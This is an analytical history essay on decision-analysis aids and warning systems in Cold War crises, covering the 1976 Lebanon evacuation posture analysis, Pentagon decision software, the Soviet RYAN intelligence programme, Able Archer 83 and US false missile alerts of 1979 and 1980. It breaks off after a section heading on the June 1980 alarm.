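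After several hours of discussion, the officers had identified four possible postures but had not agreed on one. About half wanted to leave the fleet in its normal posture, which would protect its training and its freedom to respond elsewhere, and would have the smallest political repercussions. The rest wanted a stronger posture, which would shorten the time needed to reach people in danger, but they disagreed about how strong it should be. The fleet could send ships to the eastern Mediterranean for routine exercises or station them off the Lebanese coast. The strongest posture added extra communications and airlift to the evacuation force.

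The officers distinguished five outcomes. One was no evacuation. In two others, a government in control would keep the evacuation safe, with 300 or 2,000 people to bring out. In the last two, the force would have to fight its way in and out, for 2,000 or 6,000 people. Kelly and Gulick call the safe kind "permissive" and the dangerous kind "nonpermissive", meaning opposed.

The officers scored their regret from 0 to 100 for each of the twenty combinations of posture and outcome on four criteria: exposure risk (the danger to the people awaiting rescue), political embarrassment, lost readiness and lost flexibility. Keeping the normal posture and then facing an opposed evacuation of 6,000 people, for example, scored 100 on exposure risk. The officers weighted exposure risk at 43 per cent, political embarrassment at 30, readiness at 17 and flexibility at 9 (the total is 99 because of rounding).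 According to Kelly and Gulick, officers who disagreed sharply about the posture disagreed very little about the regrets and not much about the weights, because the questions were so specific.

The combined regret is the weighted sum of the four scores. If the ships lay off the coast and no evacuation came, the officers put the regret at 1 for exposure risk, 80 for readiness, 90 for flexibility and 5 for political embarrassment:

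0.43 × 1 + 0.17 × 80 + 0.09 × 90 + 0.30 × 5 = 0.4 + 13.6 + 8.1 + 1.5 = 23.6, or about 24.

The same sum for every combination gives this table.

| Posture | No evacuation | Permissive, 300 | Permissive, 2,000 | Opposed, 2,000 | Opposed, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 17 | 31 | 74 | 74 |
| Exercises in the eastern Mediterranean | 9 | 9 | 11 | 71 | 71 |
| Off the coast | 24 | 22 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
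| Strongest | 30 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

### From regrets to a rule

The officers did not yet have a probability for no evacuation, so they had the computer calculate the expected regret of each posture for probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent, in ten-point steps. These are some of the results, with the lowest regret in bold.

| Chance of no evacuation | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
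| Normal | 57 | 46 | 40 | 29 | **23** | **0** |
| Exercises | 51 | 42 | 38 | 30 | 26 | 9 |
| Off the coast | 27 | 27 | **26** | **26** | 25 | 24 |
| Strongest | **26** | **27** | 27 | 28 | 28 | 30 |

Under the resulting rule, the staff would keep the normal posture if the chance of no evacuation was at least about 60 per cent, put ships off the coast if it was between 30 and 60 per cent, and adopt the strongest posture if it was below 30 per cent.

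Ships off the coast are not the best choice for any of the five outcomes taken alone, but they are the best overall choice in the middle of the range because their highest regret is 32, against 74 for the normal posture. Exercises in the eastern Mediterranean are the best choice for a permissive evacuation, but they are nearly as bad as the normal posture for an opposed one and are never the best overall choice.

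The intelligence officers then estimated the probability of an evacuation by working through a chain of events. It depended on the level of fighting, which depended on the coming Lebanese elections. It also depended on what the Syrian army did and whether Israel responded. They arrived at about 50 per cent, so the analysis favoured ships off the coast. The whole exercise took about three hours.

### A lead of two points

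At 50 per cent, stationing ships off the coast scores two points better than the strongest posture and three points better than the normal posture, on a scale of 100. The officers had mostly scored their regrets in round tens, so differences this small are not very reliable.

An officer who gave slightly more weight to readiness would have reached the opposite recommendation from the same evidence. The regret for lost readiness is 80 for ships off the coast and 0 for the normal posture, whatever happens in Lebanon. Each extra point of weight on readiness therefore adds 0.8 to the total regret for ships off the coast and nothing to that for the normal posture. Raising the weight from 17 to 21 adds 3.2, which is enough to put the normal posture ahead.

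The choice of posture is also sensitive to the probability. The rule puts the switch to the normal posture at 60 per cent because the computer moved in steps of ten, but the two lines cross at about 56. An intelligence staff that says "around 50 per cent" does not mean to rule out 56.

The more robust result may be that the choice of posture didn't matter much at 50 per cent, since the best and worst were only four points apart by the officers' own values. Any good argument from outside the model could reasonably have settled the matter.

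Kelly and Gulick recommend testing such changes, which the software made easy. But they expect that officers will gain confidence and material for their briefing when the analysis confirms what they already thought, and will "no doubt" hold back their recommendation until they have more data when it contradicts them. Officers who behave this way will check the calculation only when they dislike the result.

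### The missing reaction to the ships

Syria and Israel appear in the analysis only as possible causes of an evacuation. The tree has no branch for Syria, Israel, the Soviet Union or a Beirut militia reacting to the arrival of American warships. The nearest thing is the political score, which gives the strongest posture a regret of 10, or 3 points after weighting, if no evacuation follows.

Entering a higher chance of evacuation for the stronger postures would not have solved the problem, because the officers measured regret rather than loss. Kelly and Gulick point out that a quiet month with the fleet in its normal posture and an opposed evacuation with the fleet fully prepared both have zero regret for exposure risk, although anyone would prefer the quiet month. Expected regret is certain to rank options in the same order as expected loss only if every option faces the same probabilities,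 so the two rankings can differ when an option can itself bring about a bad outcome.

In the extreme case, having ships off the coast would make an evacuation certain. The expected regret of sending them would then rise only from 26 to 27, because they would be well placed for an evacuation. This is still below the 29 for the normal posture, so the calculation would have favoured sending the ships even if they caused the emergency.

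To avoid this, a staff has to count how bad each outcome is in itself. Suppose an evacuation is 100 points worse than no evacuation, even with the fleet in the right posture for each. If ships off the coast raise the chance of an evacuation by 3 percentage points, they add 3 points to the expected loss, which cancels their advantage over the normal posture. Nobody could have estimated that effect to within 3 percentage points, so the staff could fairly have told the commander that the decision depended on whether the ships would calm or alarm the people watching them.

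Officials in Washington were thinking about how others would see the ships. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Lebanon Crisis* (1976), a folder of White House papers, includes a briefing of 7 April according to which units of the fleet had moved closer to Lebanon both for a possible evacuation and "to show our serious concern". The State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting*, from the same spring, record an argument in the White House's crisis committee about how Syria would react to a preventive American move into Lebanon. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, thought it would bring Syria in "for sure", while William Clements of the Defense Department believed that Arab pressure would hold Syria back. They were arguing about troops rather than ships, but a decision tree can show this kind of disagreement as a chance event with two branches.

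### What happened in June

On 16 June 1976 gunmen in Beirut kidnapped and killed the new American ambassador, Francis Meloy, his economic counsellor and their driver. The embassy's latest count of potential evacuees was 6,328, slightly above the staff's worst case. The next day President Ford met his advisers to consider convoys to Damascus, evacuation by sea and a helicopter landing with military protection. According to the briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, a military operation might draw fire and provoke hostility towards Americans who stayed behind.

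In *diplomacy can save day*, Lambrakis, who had taken charge of the embassy in Beirut, recalls that the British chargé d'affaires stormed into his office and accused the Americans of preparing to invade, as they had in 1958. Lambrakis and his staff, including the military attaché, advised Washington against landing Marines, and Ford decided not to. This is one man's recollection, written decades later in an article praising diplomacy. Still, if a close ally could mistake rescue preparations for an invasion, a militia on the waterfront might have too.

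Shelling closed the road to Damascus, and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which held much of West Beirut, agreed to an evacuation by sea. A White House call script in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes the evacuation as an administrative operation, not a combat one. On 20 June an unarmed landing craft evacuated 276 people while armed Palestinians guarded the shore. According to Wikipedia's *Operation Fluid Drive*, three Soviet warships shadowed the American ones.

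The evacuation was permissive and involved about 300 people at first. In the officers' table, exercises in the eastern Mediterranean are the better choice for that outcome, with a regret of 9 against 22 for ships off the coast, but that doesn't make the officers' recommendation a mistake.

The sensitivity analysis varied the chance of an evacuation but not the chance that an evacuation would be opposed. The expected regrets imply that the staff put the chance of opposition at about two in three. If it falls to one in three, with the chance of an evacuation still at 50 per cent, the expected regrets become about 20 for the normal posture, 19 for exercises, 24 for ships off the coast and 28 for the strongest posture. Exercises, which never came first before, now have the lowest expected regret.

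The evacuation was permissive because the armed factions consented to it, so the options should have included an attempt to obtain that consent. A military staff had no authority to negotiate with the PLO, and even Kissinger had to go through Egyptian, Saudi and French intermediaries because of a promise to Israel. But the staff could have told its commander how much such an agreement would reduce expected regret. At 50 per cent, cutting the chance of opposition from two in three to one in three reduces the lowest achievable expected regret from 26 to 19, a far larger reduction than the officers could get by switching between postures.

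### OPSEL, RSCREEN and OPGEN

Decisions and Designs turned the method into programs that a staff could run without a professional analyst. In April 1979 it installed two of them on an IBM computer in the Joint Operations Division, which served the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the Pentagon.

OPSEL, short for "option selection", automated the Lebanon procedure. The user entered options, outcomes, probabilities, regrets and weights, and the program calculated expected regrets and sensitivities. It required a well-trained user and took three to five hours. The user also had to specify whether the probabilities depended on the option chosen, which matters when a posture might provoke someone. But OPSEL still ranked the options by expected regret, so the ranking could mislead in the way just described.

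RSCREEN ("rapid screening") needed only about an hour and less training, partly because it left out probabilities. The users' manual, *Documentation of Decision-Aiding Software* (Gulick and Allardyce, 1979), describes three templates, or ready-made lists of criteria: one for projecting force for political purposes, one for positioning forces for a possible evacuation and one for risky choices in general. The user scored the options on each criterion from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. Each criterion's weight depended on the size of the gap between the best and worst options, so communications got no weight if they were equally good under every option, however important they were in general.

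Without probabilities, RSCREEN could not produce an action threshold. The manual also limited it to problems where the user had already clearly identified the options, and warned against interpreting its results blindly.

OPGEN ("option generation") gave users some help finding options. It stored generic options, uncertain events and criteria for each kind of recurring crisis. The user made a rough calculation with these, dropped the weak options, added variations on the promising ones and then scored the regrets for the resulting options in detail. This could help a tired staff remember possibilities, but only those that somebody had stored beforehand or thought of on the day.

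By June 1979 the operations staff had used RSCREEN, while OPSEL had received less attention. Officers who saw them mostly commented on how much training the programs required and asked for fewer numbers and more graphics.

*Issues in the Design and Evaluation of Decision-Analytic Aids* (Adelman, Donnell and colleagues, 1984) summarises an evaluation of RSCREEN by Sage and White, who interviewed staff and had senior military students try the program. It rated very well for logical soundness, and respondents believed it would improve decisions but doubted that it suited a crisis. It took too long for the division's usual work, did not address its particular needs and lacked support from senior officers. The division never adopted it. Decision aids may have attracted users more easily than EWAMS did, but they did not always keep them.

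Adelman and colleagues blame the failure on the lack of user involvement. They compare the program with a nearly identical one that the Marine Corps used to assess the combat readiness of its units. Five colonels worked on that program with the analysts for a year and chose the criteria and weights themselves, and the Corps put it into routine use. But readiness inspections also happen regularly in peacetime, so officers get practice and have time to enter scores. Crises are rare and hurried, and involving the users would not change that. Adelman and colleagues also worked for the firm that made both programs, so they had some reason to prefer an explanation that did not fault the method.

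They explained well why people avoided such aids. Using one takes effort immediately, but the benefit comes later, if at all, and bad luck can make a sound decision look foolish. They suggested, among other remedies, rewarding the user between stages with music, jokes or a video game, which seems impractical in a command centre during a crisis.

### Whether the method improved decisions

In *Empirical Evaluation of a Decision-Analytic Aid*, Christen and Samet (1980) tested whether officers decide better with the method, which case studies cannot show. They ran a controlled experiment with 24 naval reserve intelligence officers. Half used OPINT, a program from the same firm, which also worked with regrets, and half used only their own judgement. Each officer read five intelligence summaries in each of two invented crises, one leading up to an attack and the other not, and chose an alert level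 after every summary. The experimenters counted the highest alert as correct before an attack and no alert as correct otherwise.

| Alert level chosen | Attack coming, with aid | Attack coming, no aid | No attack, with aid | No attack, no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 7% | 8% | 10% | 40% |
| Military vigilance | 8% | 25% | 37% | 52% |
| Simple alert | 18% | 47% | 18% | 8% |
| Reinforced alert | 67% | 20% | 35% | 0% |

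When an attack was coming, officers with the aid chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent without it. When no attack was coming, aided officers chose correctly 10 per cent of the time and unaided officers 40 per cent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. It is still worrying that aided officers chose the highest alert in 35 per cent of these cases, while unaided officers never did.

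The base rate of attacks determines which group is correct more often. Attacks came in half of these scenarios. If the same percentages held elsewhere, the unaided officers would be correct more often whenever the chance of an attack was below 39 per cent, as it must be in nearly all real alarms.

That comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad, although the officers did not. Christen and Samet attribute the result partly to weaker evidence in the no-attack scenarios and partly to the officers' cautious values. If being caught unprepared is four times as bad as a needless alert, the highest alert is justified at any probability of attack above 20 per cent. The program may have applied those values more consistently than officers do in their heads. But because the scenarios fixed in advance whether the enemy would attack, the experiment could not measure the risk that an alert would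 provoke an attack. That risk matters to a command worried about unintended escalation, since the method makes officers readier to order the highest alert.

The officers did not simply follow the program, either, since its recommendations were correct about a third more often than the choices of the officers who received them.

### The Rambo exercise and the price of information

Decisions and Designs taught the method with an invented crisis in training sessions for students at the US Army War College and for senior intelligence analysts. In the crisis, the premier of Rambo, a tiny island state, has long denounced the United States. Analysts put the chance that he has installed missiles at 60 per cent. Washington can raid the base at night, warn him to remove the missiles within 48 hours, or wait.

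Kelly and Gulick leave the regrets for students to fill in. The figures in the second and third columns are made up for illustration, and the other figures follow from them. The 86 and 27 per cent columns show the position after a spy's report.

| Option | Regret if missiles | Regret if none | Expected at 60% | Expected at 86% | Expected at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 0 | 90 | 36 | 13 | 65 |
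| Warn | 30 | 20 | 26 | 29 | 23 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 60 | 86 | 27 |

At 60 per cent a warning is best. The second half of the exercise then offers another choice, to contact an agent on the island who is 80 per cent reliable. If this means that he is right four times in five whether or not there are missiles, Bayes' rule gives

P(missiles | he reports missiles) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86 per cent,

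P(missiles | he reports none) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27 per cent.

With these regrets, a report of missiles changes the best option from a warning to a raid, while a report of no missiles leaves it unchanged. The first report has a 56 per cent chance and the second 44 per cent, so the expected regret with the agent's help is 0.56 × 12.9 + 0.44 × 22.7, or 17.2, compared with 26 without it. His report is therefore worth 8.8 points, all from the cases in which it changes the decision.

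In the exercise, the contact has an even chance of exposing two agents, who would then go to prison. If exposure also means that no report arrives, the attempt is worth making only if their capture is rated as a loss of less than 8.8 points on the same scale. Even with an 86 per cent chance that the missiles are at the base, one raid in seven would hit a base with none.

The same arithmetic suggests that the officers in 1976 had more to gain from better information than from choosing between postures. On their figures, a perfect forecast would have cut the expected regret from 26 to about 10. No such forecast existed, but a much less accurate one might still have cut it by more than the two points that separated the leading postures, if it had come early enough to move the ships.

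A student could do every step of the Rambo exercise correctly without asking what the premier was afraid of. In the briefing, Washington believes that any missiles on the island will be used against the United States, so the only uncertain event in the tree is whether they are there. But the premier has just accused the Americans of trying to assassinate him, and reservists are reporting for duty unprompted. A country that expected an invasion might also behave this way. In that case, a 48-hour ultimatum could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, and the capture of two American agents would seem to prove the premier right. An offer through a neutral embassy to promise not to invade in exchange for an inspection of the base would also provide information, without putting any agents at risk.

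## The Soviet RYAN programme and its computer model of American intentions

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was in much the same position as the premier in the Rambo exercise. Its intelligence services ran a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to find out whether an American attack was coming. It appears in some documents as VRYAN, where the V stands for "surprise".

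Most of what is known about the programme's computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but it never had access to the model's data.

### What officers abroad had to count

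Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference in May 1981 that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He gave a special institute until November to draw up the first instructions for officers abroad, and some of them thought the haste produced poor requirements. Soviet radars and satellites could detect missiles only after launch. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II missiles that NATO was about to deploy in West Germany would cut Moscow's warning to about eight minutes. RYAN was meant to give days of warning by detecting the decision to attack and the preparations for it.

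The best source would have been an agent close to Western leaders. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, a study based largely on the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, explains that indicators were used where no such agent existed. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, lists what officers were to look for: unusually full car parks at government buildings, protective suits for troops, blood drives, museums sending their collections away, transfers of money to neutral countries and the mass slaughter of livestock. The advisory board adds the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings.

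KGB stations, Soviet military intelligence and allied services all collected intelligence for the programme. In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. The same directive gave an estimate of seven to ten days between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack. If the decision was equally likely to fall on any day of the fourteen-day cycle, there was a 29 to 50 per cent chance that the missiles would arrive before the next routine report was due. The programme therefore depended on officers' judgment of when something looked wrong enough to send an urgent cable.

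### The model and its numbers

In the late 1970s, according to the advisory board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without a computer. The resulting model had a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

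The computer model produced a single number for Soviet power, on a scale that fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100.

| Reading for the Soviet Union | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

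This number measures relative strength, not American intentions. KGB analysts treated it as a warning because they assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The reading could get worse even while the Soviet Union grew stronger. For example, if Soviet power rose by 5 per cent and American power by 20 per cent, a reading of 50 would fall to about 44.

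The margin between 45 and 40 was also small for such a crude measurement. An analyst who overstated American power by one-eighth would have turned a true 45 into a 40. Random errors across 40,000 elements would mostly cancel out, but errors from bad weights or a habit of overrating the opponent would not.

The board's report also contains a statement, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any such plan, and the model could not have justified one. Suppose being struck first carries a loss of 50, as in the earlier examples, and starting the war carries a loss of 45. Striking first then has the lower expected loss only if the chance of an American attack is above 45/50, or 90 per cent, and a ratio of national strengths cannot show that an attack is that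 likely.

The board inferred what the model would have shown about a nuclear war from American simulations. These suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The model is not known to have produced this result. About 1,500 warheads would still be more than enough to deter any sane attacker, so a political leader could consider the forces adequate for preventing a war even if a planner found them inadequate for fighting one.

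Colom Piella suspects that the board treated two separate systems as one. One, at the Ministry of Defence, compared the strength of the two sides. The other, at KGB headquarters, was supposed to process RYAN's indicators. If so, the scale of 100 and the blood drives never belonged to the same program. The German files cannot confirm this, but it would explain why a system with 40,000 elements existed alongside a list of indicators that, according to Miles, had 292 entries and was not completed by the KGB until 1986.

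### How a list of signs can produce alarm

The items Miles describes are all signs that an attack is coming. A list like this can mislead even if every report is true. Suppose it has 20 independent signs, each of which appears in 10 per cent of ordinary fortnights and 30 per cent of fortnights before an attack. In an ordinary fortnight, an officer will find two of them on average. Each is three times as likely before an attack, so the two together multiply the odds of an attack by 9.

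But the absence of the other 18 signs is also evidence. Each had a 70 per cent chance of being absent before an attack and a 90 per cent chance otherwise, so each absence multiplies the odds of an attack by about 0.78, and all 18 multiply them by about 0.011. Together with the ninefold increase from the two signs that appeared, this should cut the odds to about a tenth of what they were (9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.1). A headquarters that hears only about the two signs will instead raise the odds ninefold. If it does the same two weeks later, it will have raised them 81-fold over a normal month.

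Regular reports of "nothing found" could have supplied the missing evidence, but according to the advisory board, the KGB's London station often failed to send its fortnightly report and Moscow had to remind it. When the station did report a sign, a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They still forwarded whatever they could find because Moscow wanted it. Their disbelief was useful evidence, since they lived in the country that was supposedly preparing for war, but the reports did not include it.

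KGB reports from abroad also customarily omitted specific sources. In March 1984 the London station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". A reader in Moscow could not tell that the information came from a newspaper. If military intelligence or an allied service had sent the same story, it could easily have looked like independent confirmation.

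The board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried. This is plausible, but the evidence is narrow. The best examples come from the KGB's London station, and probably from one officer there, Oleg Gordievsky, who was secretly working for the British. The blood donors and the newspaper story also date from the spring of 1984, months after the NATO exercise that the cycle is often used to explain.

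### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. According to the board, the 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. Some historians have dated its start to 2 November, but Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) disputes this, citing a US Air Force after-action report.

The exercise included new release procedures and simulated NATO's forces moving from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, points out that such changes matched indicators on the KGB's list. The February directive had described nuclear consultations within NATO as a probable stage of preparation for an attack, and the exercise rehearsed them. Soviet planners also had reason to distrust exercises,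 because their own war plans often used them as cover for an offensive.

The advisory board reports an unusually strong Soviet reaction. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Routine flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe about an increased alert at American bases.

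Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought the officers had decided correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told them that the Soviet Union might be afraid. In May 1984 a US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict.

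The board mainly objected that the estimate offered a single explanation. It wanted analysts to set out each possible explanation, with a rough probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. A staff could do this with decision analysis. Suppose that toning down an exercise sacrifices training worth 1 unit, and averts an expected loss of 20 units if the Soviet fear is real. The change is worth making once the chance of real fear exceeds 5 per cent, so the staff can act while its analysts still believe that the other side is probably bluffing. Cancelling the Pershing missiles would have been a far larger concession and needed much stronger evidence.

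The White House had already taken a precaution of this kind. According to Miles, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. When Reagan saw the reported indicators, he said "maybe they are scared of us" (National Security Archive, 2013) and wanted to explore the question face to face.

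### Whether the Soviet leaders expected an attack

The advisory board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found it hard to tell how much, and it noted that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. A CIA historical study (1997) judged that genuine fear explained the scare better than disinformation did. The National Security Archive (2015) regards the board's report as strong evidence that the scare was real. It had suggested in an earlier collection of documents that Soviet leaders were both posturing and afraid.

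Miles finds no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack during Able Archer. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and the Stasi's spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear release communications and believed that they would recognise a real order. In September, the General Staff had readily accepted that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Miles adds that the claim of a panic over Able Archer rests largely on Gordievsky, and that nobody has found the urgent telegram he described.

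This is a strong case that war was not close, but it has gaps. The Soviet archives that could settle the matter are mostly closed. Many of the witnesses were senior officials who would have been reluctant to admit to panic. Colom Piella, who also rejects the idea of a nuclear crisis, concedes that nobody has satisfactorily explained the unusual military movements.

Miles argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when anyone who feared a disguised attack would have been most alarmed. The board says only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November. If it lasted until then, the argument fails. Miles also sees the alert partly as a signal to Washington that Soviet forces were ready. But a signal has to be visible, and the board reports that commanders ordered many of the measures to be carried out in secret. Secrecy fits better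 with forces trying to prepare for an attack without provoking one.

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders had a general fear of falling behind, but only weak evidence that any of them expected a missile attack under cover of Able Archer. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

### What influence the model could have had

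If the board is right about the fear, the model may have made it more convincing. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspects that a seemingly scientific figure appealed to them. But the board calls the model's influence on the Politburo unclear. The reading of 45 doesn't resolve this, because it dates from 1984 and there is no published figure for November 1983.

If Miles and Colom Piella are right, RYAN's computer did not influence that month's events because it wasn't working yet. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". On this reading, distrust of the computer was a safeguard. The head of East German foreign intelligence thought RYAN a waste of time, and a senior party official argued that a Soviet computer deserved no more trust than the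 American ones that had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks.

The reports themselves could still have had influence while the computer was unfinished. KGB officers were already answering the February directive, and their superiors could read an alarming cable without any software. Colom Piella suggests that the KGB may have wanted the answers only to test its indicators, but the German files do not show why it sent the directive. The list could therefore have done some harm before the computer was working.

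The KGB eventually worried about false alarms. In August 1984 it agreed with the Stasi to revise the indicators and warned against being deceived by faulty ones. According to a memorandum of talks between the two services, summarised by the University of Maryland Digital Archive, the indicators were to be "objective" and hard to manipulate. This might protect against enemy deception, but not against a KGB officer in London who needed something to report. The programme ran until November 1991. The last head of the KGB said that by then it had shrunk to periodic reports that nobody intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

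## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

RYAN's officers had two weeks between reports, but an officer watching for missiles in flight has only minutes. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a series of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), puts the time from launch to impact at about 30 minutes for a Soviet land-based missile and less for one fired from a submarine. The report and memos declassified since then document the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 almost minute by minute. The public record of the Soviet alarm of September 1983 is much less detailed.

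### Three telephone conferences

Four American command posts watched for missiles: NORAD's in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command's (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and an alternate centre in Maryland. SAC controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Infrared satellites could detect the heat of a launch, and radars could track the missiles some minutes later. When something suspicious appeared, duty officers at the four posts joined a conference call, which could be raised twice to a higher level.

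| Conference | Who joins | What it permits | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | Checking the sensors | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Steps to help forces survive, such as launching an airborne command post | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior advisers | A decision on retaliation | None, then or earlier |

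In a decision tree, each conference is a square, where the officers either stand down or go on, and the next report from the sensors is the circle that follows. Some invented losses show why the stages make sense. Let retaliating against an attack that never happened cost 100. Let waiting for the warheads to land in a real attack cost an extra 5, since submarines at sea could still retaliate afterwards. Retaliating on warning is then the better choice only if

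5p > 100(1 − p),

so p, the probability of a real attack, must exceed about 95 per cent. If putting a command post in the air costs 0.01 and saves 1 in a real attack, its threshold is 1 per cent. If starting the bombers' engines costs 0.001 and saves as much, its threshold is 0.1 per cent.

SAC's duty officer had orders to send crews to their aircraft at any sign of attack, before any conference met. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that this was because SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, as it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Now that the bombers waited on the ground, SAC had to raise their readiness at every warning, however unlikely (Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*).

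The last step, from a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference, could also depend on a single judgement. According to a White House notification table of February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a NORAD assessment of "medium" or "high" would trigger it immediately.

None of the four threat assessment conferences was caused by an attack. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the Soviet Union had fired missiles in training in March 1980, and that the possible paths of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences were for the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The senators' count leaves out earlier years. There had already been three such conferences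 in 1978 by 21 June, according to Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978). A computer error at a radar in North Dakota caused the third. That radar would be among the last to detect a real attack, so an attack was very unlikely when no other sensor had reported one.

### 9 November 1979: an exercise on the live display

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's main display showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. More than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines, according to Brown's account to Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Data from a test scenario had entered the live system, which automatically sent the same picture to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

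NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false because test scenarios are meant to look like real attacks. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute because they also had direct lines from some of the sensors. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations had called a threat assessment conference, which concluded within six minutes of the first alarm that the attack was false.

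Other accounts give different times. Francis Pym, the British defence secretary, told Parliament that the error was discovered "within seconds" (Hansard, 1979), while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time to NORAD's formal assessment. Both accounts could be correct, since an officer can doubt a display before the command formally declares it false.

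By then ten fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had taken off. The president was not on board. Brown called these launches mistakes but insisted that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. But Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a *New York Times* report of a "low level alert" at missile bases, and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown's version is probably closer to the truth. He had reason to play the event down, but he was writing in secret to a president who could check his account.

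The most famous story about the alarm of 9 November 1979 fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to 9 November, but it was the June alarm that began at about 2.26 a.m., with displays that went from 200 missiles to 2,020. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and one of them may have merged the two events.

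The press blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. But NORAD staff could not reproduce the failure in four months of tests, and their commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Brown assured Carter in November that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. The next March, test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the second day, an operator in Australia had followed a wrong instruction and put a switch in the wrong position. The attempt to keep test data out had failed, but everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of that test, so the alarm went no further than a missile display conference.

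### June 1980: stray twos

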